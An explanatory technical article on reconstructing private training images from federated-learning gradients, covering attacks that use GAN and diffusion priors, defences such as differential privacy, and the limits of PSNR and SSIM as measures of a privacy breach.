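# Realistic images reconstructed from training gradients: when they count as a privacy breach

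## What can a gradient reveal about a training image?

In gradient inversion, an attacker reconstructs private training data, such as an image, from the updates a machine-learning model produces while it learns. Early attacks handled small images and often left visible noise. Newer ones use a pretrained image generator and can return pictures that look like photographs. Some of the detail comes from the private image, but some may come from the generator, so it is hard to tell from the picture alone how much the attacker has learned.

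### Reading an image off one layer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures the error of the output with a loss function, and computes a gradient, which is a list with one number per parameter. The program uses this list to work out how to change each parameter so that the network fits the example better.

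The smallest possible network, a single unit, shows why this list can be dangerous. The unit multiplies each pixel of an image $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a bias $b$, so its output is $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Let $c$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for the bias is $c$. The weight gradient is therefore the image multiplied by the bias gradient, which is a single number.

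Suppose the image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, and $c$ is −0.5. The weight gradient is then (−0.10, −0.45, −0.20, −0.35) and the bias gradient is −0.5. Anyone with these five numbers can divide the first four by the last and recover the image exactly. Without the bias gradient, they could still recover the image up to an overall brightness factor.

Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, drew attention to leaks of this kind and proposed encrypting the gradients. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, later proved a more general version. If a network begins with a stack of fully connected layers, in which every unit is connected to the whole input, an attacker can compute the input from the gradient regardless of the later layers, provided the relevant gradients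 are not all zero. Most image classifiers instead begin with convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the picture. The filter's gradient sums the contributions from every position, so the division no longer works.

### Federated learning and the curious server

A gradient is a privacy problem only if somebody else sees it, as happens in federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed this method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) as a way to train on data that stays on people's phones. A central server sends the current model to selected participants, called clients. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns only the update. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts another round. In the simplest version, the update is a gradient. In the more common version, the client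 takes several training steps before sending its update. Developers have applied federated learning to hospital records and to text prediction on phones.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data it came from and will generally contain much less. They also said that clients must still place some trust in the server. In their example of a leak, a model represents a text only by the words in it, so the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

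Most research on the subject assumes an "honest-but-curious" server. As Geiping and colleagues define it, this server may store and analyse each user's updates, but it may not alter the model's architecture or send out manipulated parameters. A malicious server could reconstruct images much more easily, for instance by putting a fully connected layer at the front of the network and doing the division above. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such tampering as easy for clients to detect.

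### Searching for an image that fits

With a convolutional network and an honest server, the attacker usually has to search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, built the first stand-alone attack of this type. The attacker starts from random noise and a guessed label, runs both through the shared model, and computes the gradient that this dummy example would have produced. The attacker then compares the dummy gradient with the one the client sent, changes the dummy pixels slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, $y$ for the label and $g$ for the observed gradient, the attacker looks for

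$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; D\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\theta(x, y),\; g\big),$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance between gradients. The label is usually the easy part, since attackers can often work it out from the gradient of the last layer.

Zhu and colleagues reconstructed small images from four datasets with a mean squared pixel error below 0.03, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. An earlier attack that used a generator had errors above 0.2. But Zhu and colleagues' attack was easier because the network had random, untrained weights and they had replaced its activation functions with smoother ones.

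Geiping and colleagues made the search work on realistic networks, largely by changing $D$. Zhu and colleagues had used the squared difference between the gradients, but Geiping and colleagues compared only their directions, reasoning that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits the image. They recovered recognisable photographs from a trained 152-layer classifier, though the results varied greatly between pictures. Two photographs of a tench, a fish, leaked a lot of information, while one of a black swan leaked almost nothing usable.

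### Why many images fit the same gradient

A good match between gradients does not guarantee a good match between images. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, found that even a single image can have a twin, a dimmer copy that produces exactly the same gradient. When they started a search for a matching gradient close to the twin, the search settled on the twin.

Twins are a special case of a wider problem, which Zhu and Blaschko describe by counting unknowns and equations. Each pixel is an unknown, and the gradient and the network's structure supply equations that constrain it. If a layer near the input supplies too few, extra parameters in later layers cannot make up for it. In their tests on small colour images, the mean squared error of the reconstruction was about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for a network with enough equations and around 0.06 for networks with too few, however many parameters those networks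 had.

Real updates make things harder, because a client normally averages the gradients of a whole batch of images before sending anything:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\theta(x_j, y_j).$$

If the single unit processes two images with the same $c$, the division gives the average of the two images. A pixel value of 0.5 could come from 0.2 and 0.8, or from 0.4 and 0.6, and we can't tell which from that unit's gradient. A larger network has many units that weight the images differently, so it supplies more equations, but the number of unknown pixels also grows with every image in the batch.

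Averaging gradients over a batch makes images harder to reconstruct, but it can still leave individual images exposed. Guo and colleagues derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image resolution. Their proof assumes that the search has a single best answer, which the twins show can fail. Their experiments are better evidence, and in them larger batches and images did make attacks less accurate. Geiping and colleagues inverted the averaged gradient of 100 small images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but in a few the object was still easy to make out.

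Averaging a gradient over a batch hides the individual images only in combination with the right model architecture. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack on models that use ReLUs, a common type of unit that switches off for some inputs. When only one image in the batch activates a unit, dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that image exactly. The attacker then subtracts that image's contribution from the whole gradient, which isolates further images, and repeats the process. A server that only observed training recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The attack requires a fully connected first layer with ReLU units, which image classifiers rarely have.

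Compression and noise remove information more directly. If a client sets the smaller entries of its gradient to zero, the attacker has fewer equations to use in reconstructing the image. If the client adds random noise, the attacker can't distinguish between images whose gradients are similar. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, deleting more than 20% of the entries stopped the attack. Noise with a variance of 10⁻² also stopped it, but cut the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. These results depend on the attack as much as the defence. In *Learning to Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a separate model on auxiliary data to turn gradients into images, and it broke compression defences that had looked very effective.

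### What the attacker adds

When many images fit, the attacker needs some way to choose among them. That is the job of a prior: what the attacker knows about likely images before seeing the gradient. In the formula it appears as a second term,

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; D\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\theta(x, y),\; g\big) + \lambda\, R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is large for implausible images and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the prior counts.

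The simplest hand-made prior is total variation. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, for example as

$$R_{\text{TV}}(x) = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \,\in\, N(p)} \|x_p - x_q\|^2,$$

with $N(p)$ for the neighbours of pixel $p$. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs tend to have similar values, while in random noise they jump about, so the term pushes the search towards smooth pictures. It carries no idea of what a face or a fish looks like.

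With a single small image, this prior may hardly matter. When Geiping and colleagues removed it in a test on ten 32 by 32 pixel pictures, the average PSNR, a measure of pixel error on which higher is better, fell only from 20.12 to 19.96 decibels, well within the test's uncertainty. Priors matter more as the problem grows. According to *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024), plain gradient matching may return something that is not a natural image, especially with deeper networks and higher resolutions. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) used several priors at once to recover photographs from batches of up to 48. When they repeated a search from different random starting points, they got the right kind of object each time, but in slightly different places and with different details.

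An image generator is a far stronger prior, since it limits the search to pictures it can produce. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) presents this as a natural way to narrow the possible answers. When several images fit the gradient, the prior determines which one is chosen. Where the gradient leaves parts of the image uncertain, a weak prior leaves blur or noise, while a strong one can fill in convincing detail.

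### Model inversion

In model inversion, a close relative of gradient inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct training data using only the finished model or the ability to query it, without seeing any gradient computed on private data. With a face recogniser, the attacker searches for a picture that the model confidently assigns to a particular person. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a study that inferred patients' genetic markers from a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. Later researchers extended it to faces, then trained generators on public images to make the results sharper.

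Geiping and colleagues call model inversion the natural limit case of reconstructing images from gradients, since a finished model is the product of many accumulated updates. A gradient comes from particular images, so a reconstruction can be judged against the private image it is meant to recover. Model inversion usually targets a class or a person instead, and there may be no single image to compare against. Researchers on model inversion have therefore had to ask whether a reconstructed face shows the right person, and their work provides some of the best evidence on evaluation.

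### Differential privacy

The main formal defence is differential privacy (DP), a guarantee that limits how much any one record can change what an algorithm releases. Take two data sets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record. An algorithm $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs, $\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, an observer can hardly tell which data set was used. The usual way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD, set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). The training program first clips each example's gradient, shrinking it to length $C$ if it is longer. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$, and divides by the batch size. Clipping limits the influence of any single image, and the noise masks what remains. This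 also makes it possible to derive an upper limit on an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record. The noise protects a client from a curious server only if the client adds it before sending the update. DP reduces the model's accuracy, and Geiping and colleagues suggested that this gives companies an economic reason to use only basic federated learning.

### Realism, fidelity and identity match

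Without such a guarantee, somebody has to look at what an attack returns and judge it. Suppose the target image is a photograph of a woman in her kitchen. One attack returns a sharp, convincing photograph of a stranger. This picture has high realism, meaning that it looks like a natural photograph, whatever it depicts. A second attack returns a smeared picture in which her friends would still recognize her. It has poor realism but an identity match, meaning that it shows the same person as the target image. A third attack returns her photograph pixel for pixel. This picture has perfect fidelity, which is closeness to its own target image. It also has high realism and an identity match, because the target is a real photograph of her.

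In practice, a reconstruction can look realistic without matching the training image. Zhu and colleagues tried an earlier generator-based attack on a photograph of a house number. The result was still readable as a 9 but was no longer the original image. Guo and colleagues classified the attacks known by 2025 and found that methods that search only a pretrained generator's inputs produce images of high visual quality but don't recover the originals.

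The exact copy breaches the woman's privacy under any reasonable definition. Do the blurred likeness and the flawless photograph of someone else also breach it?

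## How does an image generator turn a gradient into a realistic picture?

A typical failure of attacks that use an image generator is to return a photograph of a stranger. The attack searches only among pictures that the generator can produce, so a good generator will return something that looks like a photograph even when the gradient contains almost no information about the target image.

### Searching among plausible pictures

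The earlier attacks of this kind use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second, trained against it, learns to tell them apart from real ones. After training, the attacker needs only the first network, the generator $G$, which turns a list of numbers called a latent code, $z$, into an image $G(z)$.

To invert a gradient, the attacker adjusts the code instead of the pixels. The gradient-matching formula becomes

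$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z} \; D\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\theta(G(z), y),\; g\big),$$

and the reconstruction is $G(\hat{z})$. This makes the search much smaller. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, while the code for StyleGAN, a widely used generator, has 8,192. A gradient that supplies too few equations to determine every pixel may still supply enough to determine the code.

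*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can work if only one image fits the gradient exactly and the generator can produce something close to that image. The code that fits the gradient best then gives an image close to the target, and the error shrinks to zero as the generator gets better at producing the target. Twin images with the same gradient break the first condition, and a private photograph of something unusual may break the second. The proof also applies only to the best code, and a real search may stop at a worse one.

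The search can also reach codes unlike those the generator saw in training, and these codes produce distorted pictures. Attackers usually add a penalty for them, which helps keep the result realistic but also pulls it towards the kind of picture the generator makes most readily.

### Adjusting the generator to fit the gradient

When Jeon and colleagues searched only the code, a plausible picture appeared quickly, but its match with the gradient then stopped improving. Their attack, GIAS, therefore adds a second stage that keeps the code fixed and changes the generator's weights, separately for each private image, to improve the match.

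A comparison of the stages used ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The client's model was an untrained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, and each gradient was averaged over four images. Searching the pixels directly, with Geiping and colleagues' method, gave a PSNR (a measure of pixel accuracy) of 13.78 decibels. Searching the generator's input code gave 14.27, and then adjusting the generator's weights raised this to 15.58. The corresponding scores on LPIPS, which measures the distance between images in a neural network's features, were 0.438, 0.323 and 0.302, where lower is better. The code search produced most of the improvement in LPIPS, and adjusting the weights produced most of the improvement in PSNR.

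In another variant, Jeon and colleagues started from an untrained generator with random weights and adjusted only the weights. This gave a PSNR of 14.70, better than searching the code of the trained generator, but its LPIPS of 0.512 was the worst of all. They suggest that an image generator's structure favours image-like outputs even before training.

"Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior" measures leakage with PSNR, LPIPS and SSIM, which scores local structure. It argues that the best reconstruction in a batch shows the threat better than the average one. By average PSNR, its attack, GIAS, did about as well on batches of 32 as the pixel search did on batches of 4.

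The attack needs a generator that suits the private images. The code search failed completely to recover faces when the generator had been trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. An attacker without a suitable generator might be able to train one on the gradients. Jeon and colleagues did this with small face images, using four rounds of gradients from 200 simulated clients, and their generator gave better reconstructions than the CIFAR-10 one. Such a generator is itself partly a leak, since whatever it adds to one client's picture comes from other clients' private data.

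### A convincing picture from the label alone

An attacker can often make a realistic picture of the right kind of object after reading only the last layer of the gradient. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this as the first step of its attack.

The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. For a single image, the gradient for the row of class $i$ is

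$$(p_i - t_i)\,h,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$, $t_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, and $h$ is the list of features that enters the layer. In most classifiers, the preceding layer never outputs negative features. Since $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, only the true class has a negative row.

Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the true class is the third, and the features are 1 and 2. The three rows of the final layer's weight gradient are then (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 1.0) and (−0.7, −1.4). Only the third row is negative, so the attacker can tell that the third class is the true one, even though the model gave the second class the highest probability. Yin and colleagues extended this method to batches, assuming that no two images in a batch share a label.

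Some generators are class-conditional, meaning they take a class as well as a code. BigGAN, trained on ImageNet, can produce a picture of a Bernese mountain dog when the attacker supplies that class and a random code. The dog would be the same breed as the one in the private photograph, but any other resemblance would be due to chance.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues searched BigGAN's codes with Adam, a standard optimiser that follows the slope of the mismatch with the training gradient downhill. On ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the search recovered nothing useful except the class label, and the picture changed with the starting point. Its PSNR was 2.4 decibels, while two methods that don't follow slopes each reached about 5.7 or 5.8. Li and colleagues chose one of these, which draws a set of codes at random, tests how well each fits the gradient, and draws the next set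 nearer to the best ones.

How much a label reveals depends on the classifier. A dog's breed is rarely a secret, but in a hospital's model the label could be a diagnosis. Leaking that diagnosis would be serious even without a picture, and a generated picture of a typical patient with the same diagnosis would reveal nothing more about the patient.

### Imitating the defence

Li and colleagues designed their attack for clients that degrade the gradient before sending it. If the attacker compares an intact gradient with a degraded one, even the true image will seem to fit badly. The attacker therefore applies an imitation of the defence, $T$, to the gradient of each candidate:

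$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z} \; D\big(T(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\theta(G(z), y)),\; g\big) + \lambda R(z),$$

where $R(z)$ is the penalty for unusual codes. The attacker can often infer $T$ from the gradient. The length of each layer's gradient gives an estimate of the clipping limit, and the share of zeros shows how many entries the client deleted. The attacker can't reproduce random noise in this way, so against noise the attack relies more on the generator.

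They tested one image at a time, again with an untrained ResNet-18. On 32 by 32 pixel faces, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the gradient, their generator attack reached a PSNR of 11.1 decibels, compared with 3.1 for Geiping and colleagues' pixel search. Against clipping, the pixel search had the better PSNR (12.7 against 11.2 decibels), but the generator had the better LPIPS (0.167 against 0.300). Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, and the pixel search compares only direction.

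Li and colleagues acknowledged that their attack did not recover the exact face when the client used a defence, but they counted the result as a leak because the pictures showed the right gender, hair, skin colour, head position and background colour. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the classifier's task was to predict gender, so the label had already revealed it. For the other attributes, they showed example pictures but did not measure how often a random face from the generator would match equally well.

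A generator can also leave out parts of the original image. In one of their examples, an ImageNet photograph showed a Bernese mountain dog and a person, but the reconstruction lacked the person, probably because few pictures of that breed in the generator's training data include a person. The person may well have been the most important part for privacy.

### Searching inside the generator

A generator builds its picture in layers, starting from the code and adding finer detail as it goes. *GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) searches these layers one after another. It first finds the code that best fits the gradient, then adjusts the output of the generator's first layer to improve the fit, passes the result to the next layer, and repeats. Each adjustment must stay within a set distance of its starting point so that the picture stays realistic. *GIFD* keeps the picture whose gradient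 fits best among those from all the layers searched.

This lets the attack produce pictures that the generator could not make from any latent code, without changing the generator's weights for every image as GIAS does. But in the deepest layers, the search found images that fitted the gradient better and resembled the private image less. Fang and colleagues got the highest PSNR when they stopped at the ninth of BigGAN's twelve intermediate layers and the fourth of StyleGAN2's seven.

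They compared several attacks on single images of 64 by 64 pixels, with an untrained ResNet-18 and no defence:

| What the attack searches | PSNR, ImageNet | LPIPS, ImageNet | PSNR, faces | LPIPS, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (Geiping and colleagues) | 17.1 | 0.308 | 15.4 | 0.417 |
| Code (Li and colleagues) | 13.4 | 0.368 | 15.1 | 0.201 |
| Code, then generator weights (Jeon and colleagues) | 17.5 | 0.254 | 20.2 | 0.127 |
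| Code, then inner layers (Fang and colleagues) | 20.1 | 0.156 | 21.3 | 0.102 |

On faces, the code search had about the same pixel accuracy as the pixel search but less than half its LPIPS distance. On ImageNet, whose pictures are much more varied, the code search was worse on both scores. The two attacks that could move away from the generator's usual output did better on both scores. Fang and colleagues described their results as pixel-level reconstruction. A PSNR of 20 decibels means a typical pixel error of about a tenth of the full brightness range, so the overall picture can be right while fine details are wrong.

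A generator can also make the result worse. Fang and colleagues tested attacks on 15 paintings of guitars, elephants and horses, using BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs. The pixel search, which uses no generator, reached 18.3 decibels. The code search reached 12.8 and GIAS reached 17.3. Only Fang and colleagues' own attack did better than the pixel search, at 19.3.

The ranking changed when the client added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the gradients of face images. The code search then had the highest PSNR, 14.9 against 13.7 for the layer search. Fang and colleagues explain that the gradient no longer contained enough information to recover pixels, but the generator still produced well-formed faces. These scored fairly well although they were quite different from the originals, because a plausible face in roughly the right position will match many pixels of any other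 face in that position.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Li and colleagues reported 5.7 decibels for their attack on ImageNet at this noise level, and Fang and colleagues measured 12.8 decibels for the same attack at the same noise level on smaller images.

### Steering a diffusion model with the gradient

Newer attacks often replace the GAN with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise. Its training program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

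$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as the step number $t$ rises, so that less of the image remains. A network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from the noisy image. To make a new picture, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise, and repeats until it has a clean image.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, use the observed gradient to steer the sampler. At every step, the noise estimate also gives a rough estimate of the finished picture. The attacker runs this rough picture through the client's model, computes its gradient, and measures how far it is from the observed one. The attacker then shifts the next step to reduce that distance:

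$$d = d_{\text{random}} + m\,(d_{\text{gradient}} - d_{\text{random}}).$$

Here $d_{\text{random}}$ is the random step the sampler would normally take, $d_{\text{gradient}}$ is the step that reduces the mismatch fastest, and $m$ is a number from 0 to 1. If $m$ is 0, the gradient has no influence and the sampler returns a random picture. For celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, the PSNR was 26.9 decibels at $m = 0.01$, 41.1 at 0.2 and 35.6 at 0.8.

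These experiments used single images of 256 by 256 pixels and a diffusion model trained only on faces. The score of 41 decibels came from a simple convolutional network and means a typical pixel error below one hundredth of the brightness range, which is close to an exact copy. Networks made only of fully connected layers gave similar scores on faces. One of them also gave 34.4 decibels on LSUN, a collection of photographs of rooms and buildings, even though the diffusion model had been trained only on faces. The gradients of these networks contain so much information that the prior hardly matters, and when the first layer is fully connected, simple division of gradient values is enough to recover the image.

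The attack mostly failed on a ResNet-18, with a PSNR of 10.8 decibels on faces, 10.0 on LSUN and 13.5 on ImageNet. Meng and colleagues propose a measure of how strongly a model's gradient changes when the image changes, and ResNet-18 scored far lower on it than the other five networks. The measure did not predict very well which of those five leaked most.

Diffusion models remove noise from images, but they can't subtract the noise in a gradient. As the sampler approached a picture that fitted the noisy gradient, its output first moved closer to the private image and then away from it. Meng and colleagues reported the score at the closest point, which fell from 41.1 decibels without noise to 15.0 with noise of variance 0.01. Even the lower score overstates what a real attacker could achieve, because an attacker doesn't have the private image needed to find that point.

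Their comparison with earlier attacks is also unreliable. For gradients without noise, they report 41.1 decibels for their own attack and 20.1 for the best GAN attack, and say that both figures come from the same convolutional network and CelebA photographs. But five of the seven scores for earlier attacks match, to the fourth decimal place, those that Fang and colleagues published for a ResNet-18 and 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures. Two of the five are listed next to the wrong attack. The gap could therefore be largely due to the easier network used to test their own attack.

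### Cleaning up a crude reconstruction

A diffusion model can also improve a picture made by another attack. In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) take public images similar to the client's, compute the updates these would have produced, and run an existing attack on those updates. They pair each crude reconstruction with its original, for about 106,000 pairs in one experiment. They train a diffusion model on these pairs to turn a crude reconstruction into the original, and then apply it to the reconstructions of the client's images.

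The clean-up model receives only the crude picture, not the client's gradient, so it cannot add any information about the private image that the crude picture lacked. It can make the information in the crude picture easier to see, because it has learned how the first attack distorts images. It fills in the rest of the picture using what it learned from public images.

In Carletti and colleagues' first experiment, the crude pictures came from an attack that separates the images mixed together in a fully connected layer's gradient. The client's model was VGG-16, which has such layers, and the images were ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. At a batch size of 256, the clean-up raised the PSNR from 12.4 to 14.8 decibels, but LPIPS worsened from 0.48 to 0.54. DreamSim, a newer distance score tuned on human judgements of similarity, improved from 0.60 to 0.44.

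The paper concluded that DreamSim, not LPIPS, was the right measure of leakage here because the cleaned pictures looked closer to the originals. They may look closer, but DreamSim responds to features such as pose and object shape, which a generated picture can get right while inventing the details that would identify someone.

The second experiment used faces of 128 by 128 pixels. The client trained a ResNet-18 on 16 images for five passes before sending its update, which is closer to real federated learning. All the scores improved, and DreamSim fell from 0.56 to 0.30. The first attack produced pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the diffusion model had to create an image with sixteen times as many pixels, using what it had learned from other people's faces. Carletti and colleagues suggest that some of the results may be good enough to recognise the person, but they report no face-matching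 test.

The method depends on the result of the first attack. When the gradient contained a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, the clean-up still helped on ImageNet. At 0.001 it lowered the PSNR from 10.95 to 10.37 decibels and barely changed DreamSim. At 0.01 it left the scores almost exactly the same, which suggests that by then the pictures contained nothing of the private images and scored the same as an uninformed guess.

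### Larger batches and fine-tuned models

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists large batches and leaks accumulated over several training rounds among the harder settings attackers now target, and says generators make attacks more scalable. Results for batches are more modest. In Fang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, PSNR fell from 20.6 decibels for one image to 16.8 for two and 13.8 for 32. In Meng and colleagues' attack, it fell from 41.1 for one image to 12.1 for eight, even with the simple network. Results from the attack that Carletti and colleagues cleaned up hardly changed between batches of 4 and 256, but that attack requires a fully connected layer and its pictures were crude at every batch size.

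Clients now often fine-tune a large pretrained model instead of training a new one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* studies this for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use numbers called positional embeddings to mark where each patch belongs. In its experiments, LoRA cut the gradient from about 21 million numbers to 3.5 million. The generator still narrowed the search, but with so much less information, GIAS returned different pictures from different starting points, often with the patches in the wrong order.

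The attack in the paper restores the missing information by changing the client's model. The server adds trainable positional embeddings to every layer, and their gradients help show where each patch belongs. This change raised the PSNR of GIAS from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels for single CIFAR-10 images and from 11.7 to 19.5 for CelebA faces of 128 by 128 pixels. On smaller CelebA images, the modified attack reached 22.4 decibels for one image, 17.3 for four and 11.9 for 32. Ordinary GIAS reached 10.6 for 32 images.

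The paper calls its server honest-but-curious because the server chooses the model before training starts and gives clients one that works as well as the standard version (97.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 97.7%). But Geiping and colleagues' definition does not allow an honest server to alter the architecture to suit an attack. This attack therefore shows a risk to clients who accept whatever model the server sends them. It doesn't show that an ordinary fine-tuned transformer leaks this much, and the scores of plain GIAS suggest that it leaks far less.

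Noise still worked as a defence. With a standard deviation of 0.1, SSIM (where 1 means an identical image) was 0.04 for ordinary GIAS and 0.03 for the modified attack. The paper reports that without noise, the attack accurately recovered the identities of individual people and cars, but its evidence is a set of sample pictures beside the originals.

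## Why can a reconstruction look better while matching the original less well?

In Fang and colleagues' tests on faces, searching a generator's codes instead of the pixels greatly improved LPIPS but barely changed PSNR, partly because the two scores compare different things. There is also a mathematical limit. If the gradient leaves some of the image uncertain, the most accurate guess and the most natural-looking guess are different pictures, and the attacker has to choose between them.

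### Comparing pixels: MSE and PSNR

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the $N$ pixel values of a target image $x$ and those of its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2.$$

Researchers usually convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where $L$ is the range of brightness values, 255 in ordinary image files and 1 if the program rescales them. A higher PSNR means a smaller error. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra 10 decibels divides the MSE by ten, and each extra 3 decibels roughly halves it.

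Percentage increases in PSNR are misleading because the decibel scale is logarithmic. Dabholkar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MAUI*, report that their attack on clients who fine-tune only the last layers of a pretrained model reached PSNR scores 40–120% higher than earlier attacks. A 100% increase could be from 10 to 20 decibels, which cuts the MSE tenfold, or from 20 to 40, which cuts it a hundredfold.

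MSE and PSNR compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position, and they weight every pixel equally. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, point out that shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way would leave the score unchanged. They also found that blurring a photograph of Einstein gave an MSE of 308 on the 0–255 scale, a PSNR of 23.2 decibels. Shifting the photograph slightly to the right gave an MSE of 871, a PSNR of 18.7 decibels, although the shifted copy still showed everything except a strip at the edge.

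This ranking is the wrong way round for a privacy test, because shifting a picture hides nothing about the person in it, while blurring hides some of the detail. The problem can easily arise in practice, since Yin and colleagues' repeated searches put the same object in slightly different places.

Weighting all pixels equally also lets a reconstruction score well without showing who the person is, because the pixels that identify someone may be a small part of the picture. *Beyond Gradients* (Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2022) describes an attacker who has no image generator but has some images from the same class as the private one. The attack searches for a picture that fits the gradient and produces activations (the intermediate outputs of the client's model) like those of the attacker's own images. One reconstructed face had a PSNR of 21.13 decibels, about as high as the best average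 in Fang and colleagues' face tests, but it had no facial features. Usynin and colleagues concluded that someone might guess the person's age and gender from it, but that any further breach of privacy was impossible.

Suppose the eyes, nose and mouth fill a tenth of the picture and are wrong by 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while the hair, cheeks, clothes and background are wrong by only 0.04. The MSE is 0.1 × 0.0625 + 0.9 × 0.0016, or about 0.0077, which gives a PSNR of 21.1 decibels. This MSE is only about an eighth of the squared error in the features, because they fill so little of the picture.

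Usynin and colleagues also tried to infer age and gender without using the reconstruction. They found which of the attacker's own photographs gave the best fit and assumed the private image showed someone similar. This gave roughly the right age for 22 of 32 images and the right gender for 12. Random guessing would get the gender right about 16 times, so only the age result suggests a leak, and that result is hard to judge without knowing how often a random photograph from the attacker's set would have matched.

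### Comparing local structure: SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) because images with the same MSE can look very different. They altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. A uniform change in brightness was barely noticeable, while JPEG compression, which discards detail to save space, did obvious damage.

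SSIM compares small windows of the two images, usually 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the results over the picture. For each window, the formula is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}}+C_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_{\hat{x}}$ are the average brightness of the two windows, and $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2$ are their variances, which reflect contrast. The covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is high when the same places are light and dark in both windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by values near zero. Identical images score 1. Of the boat photographs, the one with changed brightness scored 0.99 and the JPEG-compressed one scored 0.69.

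This is an improvement for measuring leaks, since anyone can undo a change of brightness. But SSIM is still sensitive to position. The table gives Wang and Bovik's results for the Einstein photograph, with PSNR calculated from their MSE figures. The last column shows CW-SSIM, a version of SSIM that tolerates small movements.

| Change to the photograph | PSNR | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | 23.2 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
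| Blur | 23.2 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| JPEG compression | 23.2 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Small rotation | 20.4 | 0.549 | 0.917 |
| Slight zoom out | 19.7 | 0.505 | 0.925 |
| Small shift to the right | 18.7 | 0.404 | 0.933 |

The shifted copy has the lowest PSNR and SSIM of the six, but its CW-SSIM is well above the blur's. An evaluator concerned about shifted reconstructions could therefore use CW-SSIM or align each reconstruction with the original before scoring it.

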